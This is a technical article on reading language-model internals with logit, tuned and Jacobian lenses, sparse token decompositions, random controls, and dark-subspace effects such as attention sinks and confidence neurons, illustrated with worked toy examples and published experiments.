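In practice, Gurnee and colleagues changed the definition so that their default lens measures effects on the output of the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added irrelevant tokens to the readings.

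The toy example is linear, which hides a weakness of the J-lens. A derivative describes the effect of a small change to h, but the J-lens multiplies it by the whole of h. The J-lens also leaves out anything the later layers add regardless of h, which the tuned lens can absorb into b_ℓ.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

One of Gurnee and colleagues' test prompts asks for a colour that the model can find only by first working out that the question is about Mars. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top J-lens tokens were "color", then "Mars" and finally "red". With the tuned lens, "red" was the top token from 38% of the way through the network. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but ranked below predictions of the answer.

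This happens because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output from whatever in h correlates with it, whether or not the model has computed the answer yet. Suppose h is a single number and the final value is y = h + 2u, where u is information that a later attention head will copy from another position. If u equals h on average in ordinary text, the best linear fit of y on h has a slope of 3. But the derivative of y with respect to h is only 1, because changing h does not change u. A fitted map's weight on h therefore also reflects information that will arrive from elsewhere.

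*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, explains the difference similarly. A regression finds what the model is likely to compute next when it represents basketball. A derivative describes what the model would become more likely to output if it represented basketball very slightly more, a change too small to trigger the further computation that a full "basketball" component would cause.

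Fitted slopes and average derivatives are sometimes equal, though. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein to the J-lens. If h has a Gaussian distribution and the output is a smooth function of h, the average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting linear map. For example, if y = h³ and h follows a standard Gaussian distribution, both are 3. If h is always 1 or −1 instead, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

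The contrast between a "causal" and a "correlational" lens thus depends on conditions under which the theorem doesn't hold, such as non-Gaussian vectors or information from other positions. The lenses also have different targets, since the tuned lens matches only next-token probabilities, while the J-lens includes effects on later positions.

### Comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.5

To compare the lenses quantitatively, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept. Each concept was a single token that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. They counted a concept as found at k if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into a score that equals 1 if the concept always ranks first.

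The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the association and poetry prompts. In those two sets the researchers read the vector at a position where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to name a concept.

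The ranking was reversed on the tuned lens's own objective, which is to match the model's next-token probabilities. The tuned lens did best at every depth, while the J-lens did worse than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. Predicting the output well is evidently different from identifying intermediate concepts well. On multi-step questions, removing J-lens directions from the vectors also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the directions from the other two lenses. This is causal evidence, which token lists cannot provide.

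How much the lenses agree depends on depth. The table compares their readings and the vectors each lens assigns to a token. For the J-lens, these vectors are the rows of W_U J_ℓ.

| Depth in the network | Agreement between lenses | What the readings contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Logit and tuned vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and J-lens vectors are nearly orthogonal to both. Top tokens almost never agree. | Little that is meaningful with any lens |
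| 38–58% | Similarity of J-lens and logit vectors rises from near 0 to about 0.7. Top tokens still rarely agree. | Intermediate concepts with the J-lens, mostly fragments with the logit lens |
| 62–92% | J-lens and logit readings converge, and the tuned lens stays apart. | Intermediate concepts with the J-lens and logit lens, the eventual output with the tuned lens |
| Last few layers | All three agree. | The next token |

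In the first row, the logit and tuned lenses have similar vectors but different top tokens. The constant b_ℓ accounts for nearly all of the difference in tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. So in the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens mainly because it adds the same vector to every input.

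The benchmark favours the J-lens in one respect, since the people who designed the J-lens also wrote the test and chose the kind of content the lens was meant to find. But the gaps are large on four of the six sets, and the J-lens beat both alternatives even when they averaged over only 10 texts to build it.

### How much later tokens matter

Pairing each position in a 128-token text with itself and every later position gives 8,256 pairs. The second position is later in 8,128 of them, so almost all the derivatives in the average concern later tokens.

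*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why including later positions could help. Models tend to retrieve facts about a person as soon as they process the name, so the vector at "Jordan" may already contain "basketball" and "Chicago". Neither is likely to be the next token, but the derivative of a later output with respect to that vector can still reveal them. The reviewer concludes from Anthropic's appendix that a J-lens restricted to the present position beats the logit lens only slightly, so the later positions account for most of the gain. Gurnee and colleagues, however, describe the results as fairly consistent across versions of the lens. According to the reviewer, they also found the restricted version better than the logit lens in earlier layers when they inspected readings by eye.

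Yan and colleagues tested the same question on Qwen3-8B with a different measure. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top 10 tokens. Over six tasks, the count averaged 18.7 with all pairs of positions, 17.1 with only pairs in which both positions were the same, and 15.0 with only the other pairs. Compared with using all pairs, using only same-position pairs lowered the count from 40.1 to 33.6 for multilingual prompts but raised it from 14.4 to 16.1 for typing errors.

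Later tokens therefore helped on some tasks in this model, but the lens did not depend on them. The reason may be that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the derivatives' total squared size. These are mainly pairs of nearby positions and pairs that involve a few influential tokens. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised the average count to 22.1, and keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. Yan and colleagues call their work unfinished. They did not include the logit lens, so their figures cannot show how much of its disadvantage comes from ignoring later tokens.

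### An exact map for one input

The J-lens uses one matrix per layer for every text. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden) instead computes a new map for each input. The method relies on the fact that many nonlinear steps multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x. The Swish function, for example, is x · sigmoid(x) in its simplest form. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor at 0.88 turns the function into multiplication by 0.88, which gives exactly the right output for this x.

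An ordinary derivative also includes the change in the factor. At x = 2 the derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of the function's actual value, 1.76. The J-lens has this problem because it multiplies a derivative by a whole vector.

Golden freezes the factors in the activation functions, the divisor in each normalisation and the attention weights. The network then reduces to one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Ordinary Jacobians computed on the same input did not come close to reproducing that vector. Golden tested models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

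The matrices are exact only for the input they were computed from. A slightly different vector would need different factors, so the map describes how the model computed this output but does not predict what would happen if the vector changed. Computing the map also takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. The average Jacobian is inexact for every input, but it gives each token a fixed direction at each layer, so readings from different texts can be compared.

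The J++-lens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* is a compromise between the two. It sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight matrices with separate weights.

### Why the first third stays unreadable

J-lens readings from roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are mostly noise. Their top tokens almost never match the model's next token, and their score distributions are about as peaked as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these early layers may contain no concepts that a linear method could read as words, or that the J-lens may fail to find the ones that are there.

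An experiment without a lens suggests that the model itself changes at this depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the vector moved gradually from one country's position to the other's. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country's position and switched abruptly to the other's at some threshold. This fits the first explanation, but a vector that responds gradually to a mixture may still have readable content.

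At least part of the noise must come from the J-lens, because changing the lens reduces it while the model's vectors stay the same. *R-lens* presents a variant that differs from the J-lens only in how it computes derivatives. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, the variant treats the divisor in the normalisation and the sigmoid factor in the activation function as constants, much as Golden does, and then averages over texts like the J-lens. *R-lens* reports clearer readings in early layers, fewer irrelevant tokens and some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses.

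Yan and colleagues explain such errors mathematically. A linear map cannot reproduce the curvature of the later layers, and the average Jacobian is not the best linear map when the vectors are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Their formula for the total error is doubtful because it adds an output error to a difference between two matrices, which are different kinds of quantity. The trend with depth is still to be expected, since an early vector has more nonlinear layers ahead of it.

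### Open models and a failed test on GPT-2

Anyone can now check these results on smaller models using Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, which offers ready-made lenses for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Hugging Face's article on the method gives an example from the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked the concept first from layer 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29.

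An online course chapter, *The Jacobian lens*, tested both lenses on a small open model using Anthropic's six sets of prompts, and the J-lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six. On typing errors, the J-lens scored 0.78 and the logit lens 0.43. These scores use the best rank at any layer, so a lens can score well by ranking the concept highly at one layer, even if its output at other layers is noisy.

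The outcome also depends on the type of model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that pass their vectors through the same layers several times. The researchers asked each model to think of a sport without naming it. In one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, where the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens also showed the right word, and the J-lens mainly raised its probability. These are single examples that the researchers selected, but they suggest that the middle layers are much closer to the output coordinates in some models than in others.

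*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports mixed results from a larger replication, which fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts. The fit left out the first four tokens of each text because their vectors were unusually long. The replication reproduced the findings for multilingual prompts and typing errors, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. The review tentatively attributes the failures to mistakes in the new test prompts or to the model's weaker abilities.

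The clearest negative result comes from an informal test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The tester first confirmed that setting J to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, then compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 new prompts, using the rank each gave to the token the model would finally predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer they were practically tied, with ranks of 220 for the logit lens and 221 for the J-lens. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

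Much of this is expected from Anthropic's own comparison, in which the J-lens was also the worst of the three at matching the next token in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tester also checked the probabilities that each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead. The J-lens was worse at every distance, which is harder to explain because it is built from effects on later positions. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was wider for more distant tokens. The test shows that the J-lens is a poor tool for forecasting what GPT-2 will write, but it does not contradict the main result from Claude, because neither measure tested for an unspoken intermediate concept.

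The tester also found two ways in which comparing lenses can mislead, so a good average rank is weak evidence unless someone also looks at the tokens. First, GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned constant that raises the scores of common tokens. Removing its effect worsened the logit lens's typical rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of the apparent success there came from favouring common tokens. Second, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

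### Which lens to use

The logit lens is the right choice for finding out what a model would predict if the later blocks added nothing. Its answer is exact at every layer, even when the prediction is gibberish. The tuned lens is suited to measuring how well one can forecast the model's actual prediction from a given layer, but it is a poor choice for finding the steps that lead to that prediction.

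None of the three lenses can show which token rows add up to h, because they produce scores rather than coefficients. However, a decomposition can use the rows of W_U J_ℓ in place of the rows of W_U.

The J-lens is the best starting point of the three for finding the concepts that the rest of the computation depends on, especially between about 40% and 60% of the way through the network. Closer to the output, the logit lens shows much of the same content and needs no fitting. In the first third of the network, a concept's absence from any of these readings is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. J_ℓ is an average over unrelated texts, so a token at the top of a J-lens reading is only a hypothesis about the prompt. Comparing the reading with the tuned lens can help to interpret the token. One that ranks high only with the J-lens is a better candidate for an intermediate step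 than one that ranks high with both, which may simply be a forecast of the output.

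## Describing a vector with a few tokens and measuring the remainder

Replacing the rows of W_U with J-lens vectors does not solve the pseudo-inverse's other problem, which is that it gives nearly every token in the vocabulary a small coefficient. A sparse decomposition uses only a few tokens and accepts an error:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k + r

The v's are the chosen token vectors, the a's are their coefficients, and r is the remainder, the part of h that these tokens do not reproduce. The token vectors can be rows of E or the J-lens vectors of layer ℓ, which are the rows of W_U J_ℓ.

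### Why a few tokens might be enough

The method assumes that the model builds each vector from a few directions in an overcomplete set, meaning one with more directions than the space has dimensions. GPT-2 XL's vector space can have only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with the dimension. A model could use them to represent far more than 1,600 concepts, with small errors where the directions overlap. The singular value decomposition would not find these directions, because the ones it returns are always perpendicular.

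*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of this arrangement, called superposition. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, where both features are usually zero and never negative. If h = 3, then most likely f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0. A decoder that assigns positive values to f₁ and the size of negative values to f₂ is right whenever only one feature is active. A linear decoder can only multiply h by a fixed number to estimate each feature, and even the best one leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. The pseudo-inverse is linear, and for h = 3 it gives 1.5 for f₁ and −1.5 for f₂.

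The gap between linear and sparse methods widens as more features are active. In theoretical models, a linear map that recovers every combination of m active features needs nearly on the order of m² dimensions. Sparse methods can recover them with roughly on the order of m dimensions if the feature directions are suitably arranged.

Even when a sparse description in token vectors is exact, those vectors may not be the right directions. Before the first layer, h is a single row of W_E (plus a position vector in GPT-2), so describing it by that one token is correct. But this description leaves out whatever training put into the arrangement of the rows, such as what "cat" and "dog" have in common. Later layers may depend on these shared features more than on the token's identity.

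### Choosing tokens one at a time

There are about 10⁹² ways to choose 25 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, too many to compare, so matching pursuit chooses one token at a time. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses the following version for J-lens vectors.

1. Compute the inner product of every token vector with the remainder, which at the start is h itself.
2. Add the token with the largest inner product to the chosen set.
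3. Recompute the coefficients of all chosen tokens so that their sum comes as close as possible to h, without allowing negative coefficients.
4. Subtract this sum from h to get the new remainder.
5. Repeat until the set has k tokens or no token has a positive inner product with the remainder.

Take four token vectors of length 1 in three dimensions, and let h = (5, −1, 2).

| Token | Vector | Score | Pseudo-inverse coefficient | Sparse coefficient |
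|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 5.08 | 5 |
| "spiders" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 3.4 | −0.10 | 0 |
| "legs" | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 3.25 | 2 |
| "web" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −1.57 | 0 |

"Spider" has the highest score and gets a coefficient of 5, which leaves a remainder of (0, −1, 2). The inner products with this remainder are 0 for "spider", −0.6 for "spiders", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "web", so the procedure picks "legs" next, with a coefficient of 2. This leaves a remainder of (0, −1, 0). No token has a positive inner product with it, so the procedure stops. The two tokens account for 29/30 of the squared length of h, or about 97%.

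The two highest scores belong to "spider" and "spiders". "Spiders" scores 3.4 only because it overlaps with "spider", so the best non-negative combination of the two is "spider" alone, which accounts for 83% of the squared length. Leaving out redundant tokens is the main practical advantage of sparse decomposition over a list of top scores, where variants of one word can take up most of the places. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses sparse decomposition for the same reason, to list distinct active concepts.

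If negative coefficients were allowed, a third round could add "spiders" with a coefficient of −1.67 and raise "spider" to 6.33. That combination is exact, but it consists largely of two similar vectors cancelling each other. Requiring non-negative coefficients prevents this cancellation between vectors that point in similar directions. However, the method then cannot express the −1 in the second entry, even if the model uses that entry.

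This is a particular drawback for directions with two meaningful ends, such as the difference between two average vectors. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) therefore reports both a sparse non-negative combination and the tokens with the highest and lowest scores for each direction.

The J-lens paper uses gradient pursuit, which chooses tokens in the same way but saves work in the third step. It moves all the coefficients a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest, instead of solving for the best ones. In the toy vocabulary of "cat" = (1, 0), "dog" = (0, 1) and "pets" = (1, 1), take h = (2, 1). The first choice is "pets" with a coefficient of 1.5, and the second is "cat". A full refit gives each a coefficient of 1, which reproduces h exactly. A single gradient step leaves "pets" at 1.5 and sets "cat" to 0.5, with an error of 0.5 in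 the second entry. Further steps would bring both coefficients close to 1.

### When the recipe is unreliable

Even if a model had built (2, 1) from two "cat" and one "dog", matching pursuit would return one "cat" and one "pets", a combination that also uses two distinct tokens. It picks "pets" first because that vector overlaps with both "cat" and "dog", and no later step removes it.

The lengths of the token vectors also affect which tokens the procedure chooses. For h = (1, 0.1), the inner products are 1 for "cat" and 1.1 for "pets", so the procedure starts with "pets", the longer vector, and ends with 0.9 "cat" plus 0.1 "pets". Dividing each inner product by the length of its token vector makes the choice depend on direction alone. The procedure then starts with "cat" and ends with "cat" plus 0.1 "dog".

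A theorem in the survey by Bruckstein and colleagues guarantees the answer when an exact recipe is short enough. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two vectors in the set. If an exact recipe uses fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) tokens, it is the sparsest one, and matching pursuit with refitting finds it. With "spider" and "spiders" in the set, μ is at least 0.8, so the theorem covers only one-token recipes. Even a perfectly arranged vocabulary would not help much, because any 50,257 directions in 1,600 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.025 or more, which limits the guarantee to 20 tokens. Sparse methods usually do much better than this worst case, but their success beyond the guarantee depends on the particular vectors.

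Near-duplicate tokens make the choice of token unstable. For example, if "big" = (7.07, 0.07) and "large" = (7.07, −0.07), the first choice is "big" for h = (7.07, 0.01) and "large" for h = (7.07, −0.01), although the two values of h are almost identical. If k allows a second token, the first h becomes 0.57 "big" plus 0.43 "large". A person reading the list probably won't mind which synonym appears, but a program that counts tokens, or compares the tokens chosen at two layers, could report a difference where there is hardly any.

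J-lens vectors are especially likely to overlap at some depths. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) writes each vector as a mixture of the perpendicular singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian J_ℓ, weighted by their singular values. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, all tokens' J-lens vectors consist mostly of the same few directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors of the early layers lie mostly in a small subspace, so a sparse decomposition in those layers has to choose among thousands of similar candidates.

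### The J-space

The J-lens paper uses sparse decomposition to define the J-space, the part of the residual stream that its method can describe. For a set S of k tokens, the non-negative combinations of their J-lens vectors form a cone, a region that extends outwards from the origin. The J-space at a layer is the union of the cones for all possible sets S:

J-space = { Σ aᵢvᵢ over i in S : aᵢ ≥ 0, S has k tokens }

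The paper usually sets k to 25 or less and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. The J-space component of a vector is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest is its non-J-space component. Gradient pursuit only approximates this nearest point, because finding it exactly would require checking every set.

The J-space limits how many J-lens vectors can be combined at once, so despite its name, it is not a subspace. Adding two of its members can give a vector that needs 50 tokens, which may lie outside it. The J-lens vectors together typically span the whole residual stream, so the J-space isn't confined to a limited number of dimensions either.

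The distance to the J-space depends on whether coefficients can be negative. The paper's formal appendix describes cones but defines the distance using the span of each set, which allows negative coefficients. With k = 3 in the spider example, h = (5, −1, 2) lies in the span of "spider", "spiders" and "legs", so its distance by that formula is 0, but its distance from the nearest cone is 1.

The appendix also proposes a way to compare two such spaces, such as one built from single tokens and one that includes phrases. They count as close if they leave nearly the same error on the vectors the model produces, even if they share no token vectors. Two close spaces could still give different words.

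### Why a fit needs a random control

If negative coefficients are allowed, token vectors that span the space can be combined to reproduce any vector exactly, even random noise, so an exact fit is not evidence for a recipe. Requiring nonnegative coefficients can prevent an exact fit, as in the spider example, but only if all the token vectors lie on one side of some plane through the origin.

Smaller sets can also fit fairly well by chance, because the procedure picks the best candidates from a very large vocabulary. If we replaced GPT-2 XL's token vectors with 50,257 random directions, the best one would typically account for about 1% of the squared length of any given h, and 25 chosen by matching pursuit would account for about 20%. With a vocabulary size and vector dimension as large as Kimi K3's, 25 random directions chosen the same way would account for only about 5%. Explaining 15%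 of a vector with 25 tokens would therefore be worse than random in GPT-2 XL but could be impressive in Kimi K3.

Results from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn their own set of directions for sparse decomposition, suggest the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

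Dawlah and colleagues found that the J-space component of a vector was less useful than a random subspace with the same number of dimensions for telling who did what in a sentence. They gave three open models sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and trained a linear classifier to tell from the model's vectors whether a given person was doing the action or receiving it. Using the vector at the end of the sentence, the classifier was right 57% to 59% of the time with the 16-token J-space component and 59% to 64% with the random subspace, which did better in all three models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so without the random subspace as a control, the J-space result would suggest that the component carries a little of this information.

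The comparison somewhat favours the random subspace, because it stays the same for every sentence while matching pursuit chooses new tokens each time. Still, the J-space result is no evidence that the chosen tokens are better than arbitrary directions for this purpose.

A control can also be too easy to beat. A model's vectors are usually concentrated in certain directions, and token vectors concentrated in the same directions will fit better than random ones without identifying any concept. Random directions with the same covariance as the real vectors would account for this. The J-lens paper uses a covariance-matched baseline in its analysis of autoencoder features. For another test, it randomly rotates the J-lens vectors, which keeps all the overlaps between them but breaks their relation to the model.

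### How many tokens stand out

To estimate how much the J-space holds at once, the J-lens paper decomposed vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with increasing numbers of tokens. Each additional token improves the fit, but by less and less. The paper defines occupancy as the number of tokens at which the next improvement falls below the improvement from an equally large set of random directions.

Median occupancy was near zero in the first third of the network, then rose to about 25 and stayed there through the middle layers, though occupancy varied with the context. With the number of tokens set to the median occupancy, the J-lens vectors explained more variance than the random control at all five layers shown, but by no more than 10 percentage points.

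By this definition, the last tokens counted are hardly better than random directions, so the 25 tokens in a list are not equally reliable. The theorems about finding the right combination of tokens also assume a small or zero remainder. Here the remainder is most of the vector, and it can easily change which weaker tokens the procedure selects. Dawlah and colleagues found some irrelevant fragments even among the strongest J-lens tokens for their sentences, alongside sensible ones such as "noun", "pronoun" and "Passive" in Gemma 3 27B.

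Occupancy is not a count of concepts either, because the decomposition may need several tokens to approximate a single concept whose direction lies between their vectors. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the main claim that the model stores intermediate results in a readable form. It expresses more doubt about the detailed claims about that store's structure, including its capacity, and suggests that some of them may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

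### Related and unrelated words

A second experiment tested capacity by giving the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, the experimenters counted how many of the list's words were among the top 25 J-lens tokens at any layer between 38% and 92% of the network's depth.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed the same as the list grew because earlier words dropped out. It is a total over many layers, and at any single layer only one or two of the words were present at a time.

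By contrast, lists from one category produced readings that included words the model had not yet read. After the single word "shark", the reading included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", and within a few items it contained nearly all 80 words of the category. When the list switched from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals.

The paper concludes that the model focused on the shared category rather than storing 80 separate words. The scoring method supports this caution because the experiment ranked tokens by score without decomposing the vectors. A single "animal" direction could therefore raise the scores of all animal words at once, just as "spiders" scored 3.4 with a coefficient of zero. The count could also reach 80 only because it combines several layers, each with 25 places. The figures of about 25 active vectors and about six unrelated words are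 therefore compatible, since they measure different things.

Capacity also depends on what the model is doing. In another test, Claude copied a sentence while concentrating on two subjects, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. At positions where one subject was among the top 10 tokens, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected by chance, which was estimated by pairing readings from separate prompts. When an arithmetic problem replaced one of the subjects, the remaining subject and the result of the calculation overlapped only 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance.

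### What a small share of variance means

A component can account for little of a vector's variance and still matter to the model. Suppose h = (10, 1) and the next layer uses only the second entry. That entry accounts for about 1% of the squared length but fully determines the layer's output. Variance measures a component's size, and finding out how much the model uses the component requires an experiment that changes it. In the J-lens paper's experiments, the J-space component had far more influence on some tasks than its size would suggest.

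The share also depends on what one subtracts first. If every vector contains a constant part of length 10, perpendicular to a varying part of length 3, then a perfect description of the varying part accounts for only 9/109 of the squared length, or about 8%. But a constant part cannot fully explain the low share in Claude. The J-lens paper also decomposed vectors for individual concepts, obtained by asking the model about a concept and subtracting the average over 100 others. With 16 tokens, the J-space component typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. For another set of concept vectors, made from prompts that imply a concept without naming it, 25 tokens explained about 10% to 15%.

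These last figures are raw shares with no control subtracted, so they cannot be compared with the limit of 10 percentage points. In a model with Kimi K3's dimensions, 16 random directions would account for 3% to 4% of any vector. Anthropic has not published the dimensions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is hard to say how much of the 6% to 7% is due to chance.

Most of a vector may have verbal meaning even when the remainder is large, because J-lens vectors only approximate the directions that the model uses. Suppose a token correctly names a concept, but its J-lens vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the model's own direction for that concept. The J-lens vector can then account for at most 25% of that direction's squared length. The rest goes into the remainder, even though it belongs to the same concept.

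## What token readings leave out

Part of a large remainder may be content that no token would name, such as a signal that attracts attention from later positions.

A concept can be missing from a reading because the vector does not contain it, as was probably the case for the second "plasma" in GPT-2 XL's middle layers. The vector can also contain a concept that the reading does not show. When W_U has rank d, the complete list of scores preserves all the information in the vector, but people read only the top of the list. A component that shifts thousands of scores slightly may never bring a recognisable token there.

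A classifier trained on the vectors can help to determine whether they contain information that is missing from the token reading. If it recovers the information for inputs outside its training set, the vectors contain it. If it fails, a better classifier might still succeed. The model's behaviour is weaker evidence about any particular vector, because the model may hold the information it uses at another position or layer.

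### Directions that hardly affect the scores

Suppose every row of the toy vocabulary has a third entry of 0, so that "cat" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and "pets" is (1, 1, 0). The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 9) then have the same scores, (1, 0, 1), although the second is about nine times as long. Real unembeddings also have directions that barely affect the scores.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in three LLaMA-2 models and called them the dark subspace. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this is 256 of 5,120 dimensions. Cancedda removed directions from the residual stream after one layer at a time, on 405 prompts, and measured the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Until about layer 20 to 25 of 40, removing directions that were dark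 in both W_E and W_U raised the loss more than removing random ones, which suggests that the dark subspace holds more than noise.

The damage came mainly from attention sinks. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere. LLaMA-2 puts most of this surplus on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an MLP near the start of the network adds a very long, almost completely dark vector at that position. Heads in later layers use this vector as a target for surplus attention, and the last few layers erase it.

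Two experiments support this explanation. Cancedda first swapped the dark components between prompts, position by position. This changed every position except the first, where the vector is the same for every prompt, and the sharp rise in loss disappeared. When Cancedda removed the dark component only at the first token, the rise came back. A filter that kept the dark subspace but removed the next-weakest 25% of directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

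A token list can mislead in two ways when the vector has a long dark component. If the singular values in the dark directions are practically zero, the component adds nothing to the scores, but it lengthens the vector, so normalisation shrinks all the logits and the lens shows a nearly flat distribution. If the singular values are only small, the component can still dominate the scores. Xu measured singular values in the weakest 5% of directions that were typically about 0.6 times the root mean square. With values like these, a dark component ten times as long as the rest of the vector would contribute roughly six times as much to the scores, and the top tokens would be those that happened to align with it.

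An unusually long vector, especially at the first token, is a warning sign that a token reading may leave something out. The share of the vector's squared length in the weakest 5% of directions is also easy to compute, and it can be compared with the share for a random vector, which would be about 5%. Comparing W_U with W_E can also help, since in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, for example, the sink vector is dark to W_U but not to W_E.

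These results cover one model family before instruction tuning, and they do not explain all dark content. Some later tokens that received a lot of attention also had large dark components, but their vectors hardly resembled the first token's. Cancedda could not tell whether these tokens were additional attention sinks.

### Changing confidence without favouring a token

A component that W_U cannot read can still change the probabilities, because the final normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector. Let h = u + n, where n is in the null space of W_U and perpendicular to u. If W_U includes the gain of an RMSNorm and ε is negligible, the logits are

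s = √d · W_U u / √(‖u‖² + ‖n‖²)

Without n, the denominator would be ‖u‖. Adding n therefore divides every logit by

T = √(1 + ‖n‖²/‖u‖²)

Dividing all logits by T is what the temperature setting does when sampling text from a model. If n is 1.73 times as long as u, then T = 2. Logits of (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0), and the top token's probability falls from 87% to 67%, while the order of the tokens stays the same. The match is approximate under LayerNorm, which adds a learned constant after the division. Conversely, a write that cancels an existing null-space component makes the model more confident.

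In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that some neurons in the last layer work largely this way. They searched GPT-2 Small for neurons with long output vectors that change all logits by nearly the same amount. Weight decay would probably have shrunk these vectors if they had no use. The singular values of the model's unembedding drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768, and the neurons write almost exclusively to the directions beyond that drop.

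To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss, both with normalisation working as usual and with its divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six of the confidence neurons (which they call entropy neurons), fixing the divisor removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

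They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. According to Xu's summary, the normalisation accounts for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B but only about 40% in Pythia. Xu also cites a later experiment in which researchers removed the normalisation from GPT-2 by fine-tuning. After that, disabling the neurons no longer changed the loss, as the derivation predicts.

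Some neurons write mostly to directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, and affect the prediction by changing the divisor in the final normalisation. The token list of such a neuron is nearly meaningless, because its scores are small and almost equal. The pseudo-inverse can instead exaggerate these directions, since even a modest write to them can dominate its coefficients. A long output vector with a nearly flat list of scores suggests a neuron of this kind. Recomputing the prediction with the divisor held fixed, and again with it allowed to change, shows whether the neuron acts through normalisation.

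### Small directions that decide between candidates

Xu's experiments show that the directions with the smallest singular values also affect the choice of token directly. In the earlier example of "big" = (7.07, 0.07) and "large" = (7.07, −0.07), the first entry of h raises or lowers both scores equally. The second entry has a singular value 100 times smaller, but it alone determines which word scores higher. If it is 5, "big" scores 0.7 higher and has twice the probability of "large", and if it is −5, the odds are reversed.

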